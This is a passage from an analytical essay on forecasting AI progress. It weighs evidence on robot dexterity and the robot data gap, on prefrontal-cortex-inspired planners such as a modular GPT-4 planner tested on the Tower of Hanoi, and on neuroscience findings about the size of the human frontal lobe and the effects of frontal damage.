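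The differences in level are large enough to show even in quite noisy measurements. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay on the limits of the measure, gives an example from a test of simple computer use. People completed about 73 per cent of the tasks, typically in under two minutes each, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 per cent. Yet AI could also quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable tasks. A forecaster therefore can't infer a system's ability at one kind of task from its ability at another.

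Similar rates of improvement are a better reason to think that fields are connected, but several fields could improve at the same pace without gains in one carrying over to another. Assran and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six vision tests by 4 points, to 88.2 per cent. Using more videos added 1.0 point, a larger network 1.5 and longer training 0.8, and the rest came from sharper pictures and longer clips. Companies that build language models have also used more data, larger networks and longer training, so vision and language scores could rise together for years even if nothing learned from video helped with text.

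The distinction matters most when the causes of progress change. If skills carry over, a breakthrough in robot hands should soon raise scores on other kinds of tests. If the fields merely share computing power and methods, a company could double its spending on robots and learn nothing about when machines will reason better. Tesla's cars improved slowly while scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly, which slightly favors the second possibility. This evidence is limited by where the data came from and by the car's computer, which restricts the size of the network it can run.

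People may expect a program's scores on different tests to move together because human scores do. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks recalled that a program written by Jim Slagle did better than MIT undergraduates in a calculus exam in 1961. A student who passes that exam probably has a general competence in the subject, because people design exams with students in mind. The same score from Slagle's program meant only that it could do calculus problems. Brooks also predicted that it would take more than fifty years for a program to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. Eight years later, the academic part of that prediction already looks doubtful.

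### Whether video can teach a robot to use its hands

Brooks once based his case for robots on how long evolution took to develop sight and movement. He is now a leading critic of companies that hope to teach humanoid robots quickly. He has a stake in this, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), responds to plans by Tesla and the robot maker Figure to train their humanoids on videos of people doing everyday tasks. He grants that machines learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from large amounts of data, and that this surprised him. But in each case, he argues, engineers had first put the data into a suitable form:

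- For speech, they cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separated the frequencies. Telephone engineers had developed these methods while working out which parts of a signal a listener needs.
- For pictures, they used convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. The design drew on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
- For text, they split sentences into common words and parts of words, and gave each one a position in a mathematical space where related words are close together.

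Touch has no such history, and nobody has a good way to record, store, transmit and replay it. Yet a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A camera would record the movements of her hands but not the pressure and slipping that guide them.

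Brooks therefore thinks that companies relying on video are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects that their robots are learning the wrong thing, because they learn which movement to make for each thing they sense, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He calls the expectation that humanoids will match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

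One of Brooks's readers objected in the comments that sceptics used to say much the same about language, claiming that a machine could never master words without access to the things they refer to. Brooks admits that language models succeeded without the experience of the world that everyone had thought necessary. This precedent is a reason for caution about calling any kind of data essential. But people write down much of what they know, whereas nobody films a hand to record how hard it is gripping. The same reader also noted that dexterity has no equivalent of the internet's supply of text, and that mistakes tolerable in a chatbot could be disastrous in a robot.

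Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job and an independent life. Brooks replied that she can't do everything other people do with their hands, such as finding one object among several in a bag without looking. Companies building humanoid robots promise to replace workers who do such tasks all day. The demonstration with numbed fingertips is also weaker evidence than it looks. The woman did light the match, and she might have managed better if she had learned to do it without touch.

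When a third reader suggested that other sensors could replace human touch, Brooks answered that he was arguing only against using ordinary cameras alone. This makes his claim much easier to defend but also much less of an obstacle, since a company could accept everything he wrote about touch and put sensors in its robots' fingers. Researchers at MIT have already tried something similar. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and moves its fingers by moving his own, while the robot hand records what it touches. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction.

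Brooks's point about preparing the data is now weaker in computer vision, where it was most convincing. V-JEPA 2 processes video with a transformer, which has less built-in structure for vision than a convolutional network. Engineers still cut the video into patches and give the network each patch's position, but this is far from copying the visual cortex. Touch may also need less careful preparation than Brooks expects, if someone can find a way to record it.

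Robots that fold laundry don't refute Brooks. His colleague Benjie Holson explains that the usual training by remote control gives robots no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. A robot can still fold a towel, because it only has to pinch the cloth, pull it and see whether it lies flat. Holson proposes harder tests that any eight-year-old can pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Google DeepMind's figures for its 2026 robots, which were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, suggest that Brooks was right about the near future. It is too early to judge his forecast of more than ten years.

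### The robot data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest reported set of robot data, gathered by people steering robots remotely, amounted to about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

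Goldberg doesn't believe that date. He uses it to show that robots can't follow the path of chatbots unless data arrive much faster, and he considers several sources:

- Simulated robots can practise endlessly, and this works well for flying and walking. It works badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
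- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover the exact movements of fingers from flat pictures, and Goldberg doesn't expect them to in the foreseeable future.
- Robots that already do useful work can record what they do. Today their owners save little of this, and most industrial robots repeat a few movements anyway.

Goldberg recommends making robots reliable with traditional engineering, in which each part has a job that engineers can test separately, and then using the data the robots collect at work to teach them related skills. Like Brooks, he is recommending what his own company does. That company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

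The figure of 100,000 years is useful for comparing amounts of data, but it doesn't measure how far away good robots are. Nobody knows whether using hands takes as much data as using language. A vision-language-action model learns much of what it needs from text and pictures, so it doesn't have to fill the whole gap with robot data. V-JEPA 2 learned to pick up and place objects from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, under 1 per cent of the year that Goldberg counted. It also learned something useful from internet video without reconstructing people's finger movements. The tasks were easy, though, and handling a cup doesn't require the precision that worries Goldberg.

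Li is more hopeful about simulation and expects world models to quickly narrow the difference between simulated and real objects. World Labs bought SceniX in July 2026, and in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), she and SceniX co-founder Yunzhu Li discuss how simulation could help train the next generation of robots. If they succeed, Goldberg's gap could close without anyone waiting for real robots. But Goldberg says researchers agree that accurately simulating objects in contact is a grand challenge, and the purchase of SceniX is not evidence that anyone has met it.

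Many robots working at once could also narrow the data gap quickly. One robot running around the clock produces a year of data per year, so 100,000 robots would produce 100,000 years of data in one year. But the data must also be varied, and twenty-two years of sorting packages teaches a robot very little about handling shirts. General-purpose robots would collect the right mixture, but few people will buy them until they work.

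Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence thinks that robots can get past this point soon. He argues that once they are useful enough to deploy, they will improve through their own experience. In 2025 he gave 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household by themselves. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe that the approach behind chatbots will produce humanoids able to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually beat traditional engineering, so his view is closer to theirs than his headline suggests. He disagrees about how soon this will happen, but gives no date.

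If Levine is right, robots may improve very quickly at some point in the next few years because of the size of the fleet and the variety of its work. Before treating such a jump as a sign that machines are about to think better, a forecaster would have to check whether the same models had also improved at tasks that don't involve robots.

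## The frontal lobe as a design guide

A forecaster may doubt that better movement alone will lead robots to think, but still argue that engineers could add the missing part. Most people who have tried to build that part used the prefrontal cortex as a guide. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of intelligence depends on that region, but engineers can test designs based on it before the disagreement is settled.

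### What designers hope to copy

If a glass tips over while a robot is clearing a table, the robot has to remember that it was clearing the table, attend to the water rather than the television, work out that it needs a cloth before it can wipe, and notice if it has picked up a paper napkin instead. Designers want to copy all four abilities: holding a goal in memory, choosing what to attend to, planning, and checking for errors. Psychologists use the term working memory for the kind of memory that holds information briefly while a person uses it.

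*Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) defines planning as producing a sequence of actions that leads to a goal before taking any of them. The planner must represent the present situation, the goal, the available actions and their results. It must judge those results and search among possible sequences. When one sequence fails, it has to go back and try another, so it also needs a record of what it has tried.

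Arakawa links the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the brain, to goals and attention. He links the orbital part, just above the eyes, to judging the value of things. He also reports a view that the prefrontal cortex mainly controls what other areas retain and may not store the memory itself.

Ordinary software has done some of these jobs for decades. Stanford University's *Research Discussions* (2020) notes that a conventional computer keeps its unfinished procedures in an ordered list, the call stack, while models of the brain assign this job to the prefrontal cortex. The planner STRIPS could find its own subgoals, but only after a person had described every possible action to it. Designers who turn to the brain therefore want a planner that can work in places nobody has described to it, such as an unfamiliar kitchen.

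### When to store and when to hold

Working memory has to hold a goal steady while other things happen, yet replace it promptly when the goal changes. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank proposed a solution in *Making Working Memory Work* (2006), a computer model of the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. As Arakawa summarises it, the prefrontal cortex maintains the contents of memory, and a gate controls whether it keeps or releases them. For a robot fetching a cup, such a gate might work like this:

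1. Someone says "bring the blue cup". The gate opens and the memory stores the instruction.
2. Someone else remarks on the weather. The gate stays closed and the memory still holds the blue cup.
3. The first person says "no, the red one". The gate opens again and the red cup replaces the blue one.

The model learns when to open the gate through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens choices that lead to reward, so nobody has to write a rule for it. If storing instructions leads to the right cup and storing remarks about the weather does not, the model learns to open the gate for instructions.

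In the model, this learning happens in a loop through the frontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. So even the best-known model of prefrontal memory relies heavily on brain structures outside the frontal lobe.

Arakawa compared the gate to those in long short-term memory, or LSTM, a type of neural network that engineers had been using since 1997. They had added gates to solve an engineering problem, which was that earlier networks were bad at learning from events many steps back. He thought only experiments could show whether either kind of gate was enough for a system to learn to plan.

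### Proposals for an artificial prefrontal cortex

O'Reilly returned to the subject in 2020 with Jacob Russin and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*. They looked to the region for design ideas that might give neural networks more flexible control and reasoning. Few would dispute the title if it means that networks need the abilities people get from the prefrontal cortex, but it can also mean that they need a part built like one, which requires experiments to establish.

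LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine made of six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. A configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand. LeCun likens the configurator to executive control, the psychologists' term for directing one's attention and actions towards a goal.

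However, LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, which is much of what people want from an artificial prefrontal cortex. This gap would be easier to see if he had followed McDermott's advice and given the configurator a meaningless name such as G0034. In the V-JEPA 2 trials, people broke the tasks into subgoals.

Surveys that assign AI functions to brain regions cover more of the brain, but they agree with each other less than their diagrams suggest. Arakawa assigns setting final goals to the dorsolateral area and switching between tasks to the anterior area, at the very front. The planner described below uses the dorsolateral area as the model for proposing actions and the anterior area for setting subgoals. Both sources cite brain studies for their assignments, and a designer could defend either choice.

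In *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019), Dean, Fan and colleagues give another reason not to treat the regions as a list of parts. A shrew's brain has about a million neurons and the same basic layout as a human brain, and the human cortex differs only subtly from a chimpanzee's. They write, "It's the wiring that sets humans apart." They also warn robot designers against building perception and movement separately, because mammals' brains couple the two tightly. If they are right, a forecaster can't assume that a frontal lobe is all that remains to be added after vision and movement, because the connections would still be missing.

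Dean and colleagues planned to use their blueprint to design an assistant that would help people write and debug software. Large language models now help people do both. They get most of their ability from training on huge amounts of data, and their developers did not have to organize them like a brain first.

### Separating syntax from meaning

Before most of these proposals appeared, Russin, Jo and colleagues tested an idea from research on the prefrontal cortex in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019). They began with Broca's area, a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in language. People with damage there have great trouble producing fluent sentences but still understand much of what they hear. This had led some neuroscientists to conclude that the brain partly separates syntax, the way words fit together, from meaning. Russin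 and colleagues built a network with the same separation.

They tested it on SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the hardest version, the training examples include many commands with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" appears only on its own. The network must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". People find this trivial, but the best earlier network had scored only 12.5 per cent.

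The new network processed a command as follows:

1. It gave each word a meaning that depended on that word alone.
2. Separately, it worked out each word's role in the command from the other words, leaving out the word itself.
3. For each action, it used the roles to choose which word to attend to, then translated that word's meaning.

The role of a word depends only on the surrounding words, so "jump" in "jump twice" has the same role as "walk" in "walk twice". The network therefore attends to the first word for both actions and outputs JUMP JUMP, although it has never seen "jump" and "twice" together.

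It averaged 91.1 per cent over five training runs, with a median of 98.5, so one or two runs must have gone noticeably worse. Russin and colleagues then broke the separation in two ways. When a word's meaning could also depend on its neighbours, the average fell to 42.3 per cent and varied enormously between runs. When information about syntax could influence the output directly, the average was 88.7 per cent. They took both results as support for their hypothesis, but given the variation between runs, 88.7 is too close to 91.1 to be much evidence for it.

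The drop to 42.3 per cent is fairly good evidence that keeping word order out of a word's meaning helps on this task. It is weaker evidence for using the brain as a guide, because linguists distinguished syntax from meaning long before anyone tried to build the distinction into a neural network. SCAN also suits the design unusually well, since each of its words has one fixed meaning. In English, "run" means different things in "run a mile" and "run a bath", and a network that represented each word's meaning strictly without regard to its neighbours would have trouble telling the two senses apart.

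### A planner with prefrontal roles

*A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct test, a planner built from several copies of GPT-4. The researchers first called it LLM-PFC, after the prefrontal cortex, and later renamed it the Modular Agentic Planner. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.

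When GPT-4 had to find a route through a building described in text, it often moved between rooms that had no connecting door. Yet when asked separately whether such a move was possible, it correctly answered no. It seemed able to recognize impossible moves but not to apply that ability while planning. The team therefore gave separate copies of GPT-4 separate jobs, each with its own instructions and usually two or three examples.

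| Module | Job | Brain region it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes possible actions | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the situation after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps would remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
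| Orchestrator | Decides when the planner has reached a subgoal or the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The team replaced the disks and pegs with numbers and lists so that GPT-4 could not simply recall descriptions of the puzzle. For each problem, the TaskDecomposer set an intermediate arrangement to aim for. The Actor proposed two moves and had to replace any that the Monitor rejected. The Predictor worked out the result of each move, and the planner repeated the process to look a second move ahead. The planner then took the move leading to the position the Evaluator rated best, and continued until the Orchestrator judged that it had finished.

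The team compared the planner with GPT-4 given a plain request, worked examples, or examples that spelled out the intermediate reasoning (chain of thought). They also compared it with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of GPT-4 discuss a problem without special roles, and tree of thoughts, an existing method that searches among possible steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each approach solved.

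| Task | Plain request | Best other method | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Finding a four-step route | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Finding a new route after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Choosing a route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Delivering goods by truck and aeroplane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Stacking blocks, with the task in disguise | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

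The planner did better than every other method on most tasks, often by a wide margin. It fell slightly behind GPT-4 with worked examples on the task in which the rewards change, but that task had only 13 problems. In the Microsoft talk *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (Easterbrook and Momennejad), Ida Momennejad describes the three-disk result as a rise from 11 to 74 per cent. The 11 per cent is the score for a plain request. The best rival method scored 46 per cent, so the gain over it is smaller but still large.

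The team also removed parts of the planner and tested it again on the three-disk puzzle. It solved 50 per cent of the problems without the TaskDecomposer, 32 per cent without the search, and 27 per cent without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31 per cent of the planner's moves were also illegal, whereas the full planner made no illegal moves on this puzzle. When the team examined six problems that the full planner had failed, they found no mistakes by the Monitor, Predictor or Orchestrator. The errors came from choosing poor subgoals, proposing moves that led nowhere, or misjudging which move was better. So GPT-4 was good at applying the rules when that was a separate task, but less good at finding a way to the goal.

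The researchers also supplied some of the planning. They gave the TaskDecomposer a known strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. For a fair comparison, they gave three of the other methods the same strategy, and the best of those still solved only 50 per cent of the problems. They also chose which modules each task needed, leaving the TaskDecomposer out of the route-finding tasks, for example, and the search out of the deliveries. A machine with LeCun's configurator would have to make those choices itself.

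### What the anatomy contributed

The removals show that checking, searching and setting subgoals all helped GPT-4 with the three-disk puzzle, but not that designers needed neuroscience to think of them. Showing that would require the planner to beat one designed without neuroscience that used the same language model and the same amount of computing.

Tree of thoughts is the closest comparison to the planner. It also uses GPT-4 and searches ahead, but it has only two roles, one that generates steps and one that evaluates them. It solved 6 per cent of the three-disk problems, while GPT-4 solved 11 per cent without any search. Tree of thoughts was probably a bad match for this puzzle, which makes the planner's lead over it less impressive.

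The planner also used more computing power, calling GPT-4 about 43 times for each three-disk problem, while a plain request needs one call. The extra calls don't explain the whole gap, because looking three moves ahead instead of two raised the number to about 66 without improving the score. But a simpler method with 43 calls, such as generating many plans and checking each against the rules, might have closed some of it.

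Mondal and colleagues compare most of the modules to existing engineering methods. The Actor and Evaluator resemble the two halves of a reinforcement-learning design from 1983, the TaskDecomposer resembles later methods that learn subgoals, and the Predictor resembles a world model. Only the Monitor and the Orchestrator have no obvious counterpart in earlier reinforcement learning, and they explain that the weaknesses of language models made both necessary. The Monitor, which was the most valuable module in the three-disk test, therefore had a good justification that didn't depend on the brain.

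The anatomy doesn't determine the list of modules either. Six modules share four brain regions, with two each for the anterior and orbitofrontal areas. The anatomy gives no reason to split the orbitofrontal cortex into a Predictor and an Evaluator but keep the anterior cingulate cortex whole. The modules also pass their results directly to one another, whereas Arakawa notes that there seem to be few strong direct connections between prefrontal areas, so two areas may have to communicate through a third.

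Other teams have arrived at similar designs from different starting points. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues built SPIRAL, a planner that puts three specialised language-model agents inside a tree search, because language models struggle to recover from early mistakes. *Leave It to Large Language Models! Correction and Planning with Memory Integration* describes a system for an agent that can see, with modules for memory, planning, correction and replanning. These modules overlap heavily with what Mondal and colleagues took from the prefrontal cortex.

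A model can resemble the brain more closely without planning better. Arakawa describes a model by Stewart and Eliasmith that solves the Tower of Hanoi using simulated spiking neurons and modules for the visual cortex, motor cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. It is much more like a brain than six copies of GPT-4 are, but its designers wrote the solution in by hand, and it neither learns nor searches. Arakawa thinks it would be difficult to extend to general intelligence. He also doubts that the Tower of Hanoi is a proper test of planning, since anyone who knows the method can solve it without searching. This doubt also applies to Mondal and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi results, although their route-finding and delivery tasks have no such simple method.

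The brain can still be a useful source of ideas. Neuroscience may well have led Mondal and colleagues to combine these modules sooner than they otherwise would have, much as a resemblance to morphine led Schaumann to test meperidine. But we can't tell from the test scores whether it did, because the scores would be the same if the idea had come from watching a project manager.

### Reasoning models

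Many of GPT-4's successors plan better than it did, without using separate modules. Developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to correct answers, such as breaking a problem into parts, backtracking from dead ends and rechecking results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had begun to re-examine its steps during such training, although the company had rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a required format.

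Models trained in this way now do very well in mathematics and programming, as the FrontierMath results show. They hold a goal, choose what to work on and catch some of their own errors, so they have at least part of what designers wanted from an artificial prefrontal cortex. A single network proposes, predicts and checks, often in the same paragraph of output, without a separate module designed as a prefrontal cortex.

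Training might build something similar inside the network. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt without changing the network's learned numbers. It reviews indirect evidence that, in people, this kind of learning shares brain mechanisms with the ability to combine known words in new ways, which is what SCAN tests. The prefrontal cortex is important for both. If the two are also linked in machines, a language model might acquire them together from its training data, and designers would not have to separate syntax from meaning by hand. But a shared mechanism in people doesn't show that a network has the same one.

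### The software around the model

Defenders of the brain-based view can reply that the missing part exists outside the network, in ordinary software that does the job of the prefrontal cortex while the language model does the rest. Companies rarely run a language model alone on a long task. They surround it with this software, often called scaffolding, which stores notes, runs tools and returns the results to the model. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes the usual cycle as setting a goal, planning, acting, reflecting and revising, and compares it to psychological accounts of intentional action. AutoGPT, an early system of this kind, records its progress in an external memory. Voyager, which acts in a simulated world, builds up a library of skills and refines them.

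The reply is right that memory and checking don't have to be inside the network. According to *Toward large reasoning models*, a survey of the field, placing them outside it can improve a model's reasoning without further training, though this often takes more computing per answer. Reasoning models also use more computing per answer, because they write at length before giving a final answer. Both approaches may therefore work partly because they give the system time to consider a step and reject it.

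But this division of labour doesn't match the anatomy well. In these systems the language model usually writes the plan and judges the results, while the scaffolding saves notes and passes messages. If the prefrontal cortex is where planning happens, most of its counterpart is in the model. Counting a program that saves a to-do list as a prefrontal cortex would also mean that nearly any software that runs a model in a loop has one, so a forecaster could no longer say that machines lack it.

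How much the scaffolding adds is also uncertain. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a paper on a system of several cooperating language models, notes that most of the evidence for such systems comes from benchmarks and demonstrations, and that few claims about large-scale use have been independently replicated. Mondal and colleagues did find that their design helped a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, which scored 50 per cent on the three-disk puzzle, compared with 29 per cent using chain of thought. Like GPT-4, though, Llama 3 had not gone through the newer kind of training.

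A better experiment would start with a current reasoning model and harder problems. Researchers could test the model alone, with a simple program that stores notes and checks moves, and with the six prefrontal roles, allowing the same amount of computing each time. If the model did best with the six roles, that would support using the prefrontal cortex as a design guide. If it did just as well alone or with the simple program, a forecaster would have little reason to wait for an artificial frontal lobe before expecting machines to plan.

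## What neuroscience says about the frontal lobe

A forecaster who says that machines lack only a frontal lobe assumes that the lobe is a separable part of the human brain and that it supplies general intelligence. Neuroscientists have tested parts of this assumption by measuring brains, studying people with brain damage and rewiring animals' brains.

### Whether the human frontal lobe is unusually large

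*The prefrontal cortex*, a review, reports influential measurements that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published in 1912. He found that the prefrontal cortex covers up to 29 per cent of the surface of the human cortex, 17 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 11.5 per cent of a rhesus monkey's. These figures make the idea of a missing frontal lobe sound plausible, since the part of the brain that grew most would be the obvious candidate for what makes people clever.

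Semendeferi and colleagues (2002), in *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*, measured the whole frontal lobe instead. They scanned 10 people, 15 great apes, four gibbons and five monkeys, and included all the cortex in front of the central sulcus, the groove just behind the motor cortex. It took up a similar share in humans and great apes. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, the team suggested that some areas within the lobe might have grown at the expense of others. They did not conclude that the frontal lobe was unimportant.

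Later measurements fit that suggestion. In *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) compared scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The prefrontal cortex made up 17 per cent of cortical grey matter in chimpanzees and 21 per cent in humans, while the primary motor area made up 6 per cent in chimpanzees and 2 per cent in humans. Together the two areas account for about 23 per cent in both species, so a measurement of the whole lobe can easily miss the difference.

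Measuring the prefrontal cortex by itself requires a boundary, and anatomists disagree about where to put it. A common shortcut is to count everything in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Donahue and colleagues compared this shortcut with a strict boundary based mainly on the layers of cells, and with a wider one that adds areas involved in thinking. They had too little information about chimpanzee brains to use the wider boundary for that species. The table shows the percentage of cortical grey matter that is prefrontal under each boundary.

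| Boundary | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the corpus callosum | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Strict, by cell layers | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Wider, with other areas involved in thinking | 26 | – | 14 |

The shortcut nearly removes the difference between the two species because it leaves out about a quarter of the human prefrontal cortex, as the strict boundary defines it, but only a fifth of the chimpanzee's. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara, 2025), a smaller study, compared ten brains from each of three species by a different method and also found a larger prefrontal share in humans.

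Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that about 8 per cent of cortical neurons were prefrontal in both humans and other primates. They counted neurons in one hemisphere of a single brain per species, for eight species, so the data reveal little about variation between individuals. The result also depends heavily on where the prefrontal boundary is drawn. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count that puts 34 per cent of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85 per cent of those in the prefrontal cortex, or 29 per cent of the total. That count included movement areas that most anatomists exclude from the prefrontal cortex.

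### What counts as larger than expected

Researchers who agree on the frontal lobe's share of the human brain can still disagree about whether it is surprising. Larger primate brains tend to have proportionally more frontal cortex, so the large human share may simply result from having a large brain. In *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, Barton and Venditti (2013) accounted for this in five data sets. They found that human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were about as large as expected from the size of other brain structures.

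Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the prefrontal cortex, measured relative to areas such as the primary visual cortex, was larger in great apes and humans than the pattern in other primates predicts. They criticised earlier studies for using the corpus callosum as a boundary, for not testing whether groups of species follow different patterns, and for comparing the prefrontal cortex with the rest of the brain. They thought their own comparison was more informative because the prefrontal cortex works on information that has already passed through sensory areas.

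In Donahue and colleagues' averages, the human prefrontal cortex is slightly smaller than expected when compared with the whole cortex, but larger than expected when compared with the primary visual cortex. From macaque to chimpanzee, the whole cortex grows 3.9-fold and the prefrontal cortex 5.3-fold. If the same relationship continued up to a human-sized cortex, people would have about 119 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter, but they have 105. The primary visual cortex grows only 2.3-fold from macaque to chimpanzee, and extending that relationship to the human visual cortex predicts about 82 cubic centimetres. A line through two species is far too crude to settle the dispute, and Donahue and colleagues said that even three were too few to tell whether humans are exceptional.

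The visual cortex is arguably a poor standard of comparison, because it grew so little that almost any thinking area will look large beside it. Smaers and colleagues partly answered this by comparing the prefrontal cortex with other association areas, which combine information from several sources, and again found extra growth in the human line. They also compared it with the rest of the cortex, as their opponents prefer. They found a clear human excess in grey matter using Brodmann's old measurements, but the evidence from a larger set of species was borderline. If there were no real excess, chance would produce a result that strong about one time in 16. They note that the larger dataset underestimates the human prefrontal cortex by design.

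The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems to. A chimpanzee has 23 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter and a human has 105. If the human cortex had kept a chimpanzee's proportions, it would have about 89, so roughly four fifths of the increase came from the growth of the cortex as a whole. This is better evidence that people have more of the same machinery than that they have an extra part. Gabi and colleagues similarly think the human prefrontal cortex stands out for its total number of neurons, not its share of the brain.

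Smaers and colleagues' result also doesn't show that human intelligence comes from an extra brain part. They date the frontal growth relative to visual cortex to the common ancestor of the great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. Orangutans inherited that growth too, and they can't learn most of what people can.

The connections may be more distinctive. In humans, 12 per cent of the brain's white matter, its wiring, lies in front of the corpus callosum, compared with 7 per cent in chimpanzees and 5 per cent in macaques. Donahue and colleagues could not tell whether the larger share comes from more fibres arriving from elsewhere, thicker fibres, or more branching. If it comes mostly from fibres arriving from elsewhere, copying the region without its links to the rest of the brain would leave out much of what changed.

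### What frontal damage does to planning and test scores

Studies of brain damage test the region's function more directly. Patients with major frontal damage often show goal neglect, which *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes as breaking a rule the person explicitly understands. A patient might correctly repeat that he should stop dealing cards when a bell rings, then keep dealing when it does. Keeping a goal in mind until it is time to act on it is a large part of carrying out a plan.

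Many patients with frontal damage had normal IQs, which puzzled researchers for years. One explanation, described in *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, is that the tests did not adequately measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A person can lose much of that ability and still score well on vocabulary and general knowledge.

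In Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, people pick the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain to 165 healthy people on this test. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse, and damage on the right had the larger effect.

*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern on this test among 181 patients, but 116 of them had also taken part in the earlier research, so the evidence is only partly independent. The study did usefully check that the frontal patients had about as much damaged tissue as the patients whose damage was further back, and that they did about as well on tests of reading, naming, grammar and recognising incomplete letters.

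People can lose some of their ability to solve new problems while keeping their language and perception, which is roughly what one would expect if the frontal lobe were a separable part. This is the best evidence for the claim that machines are missing a frontal lobe.

Frontal damage usually causes only a partial loss of fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people on fluid intelligence, equivalent to about seven IQ points. Most of these patients still had a good deal of working frontal cortex, so more extensive damage might well do more harm. The study found no difference between left and right frontal damage, but the studies that did find one were much larger. Daniel Tranel's group found no link between frontal damage and low scores on a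 similar matrix test.

The frontal lobe also seems to do more than one job. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. These studies found that poor fluid intelligence fully explained the patients' trouble with some tasks, such as sorting cards by a rule, but did not explain their trouble with multitasking tests, in which a person has to keep a main goal in mind while dealing with others. An engineer who built a counterpart to fluid intelligence might therefore still have to build one for multitasking.

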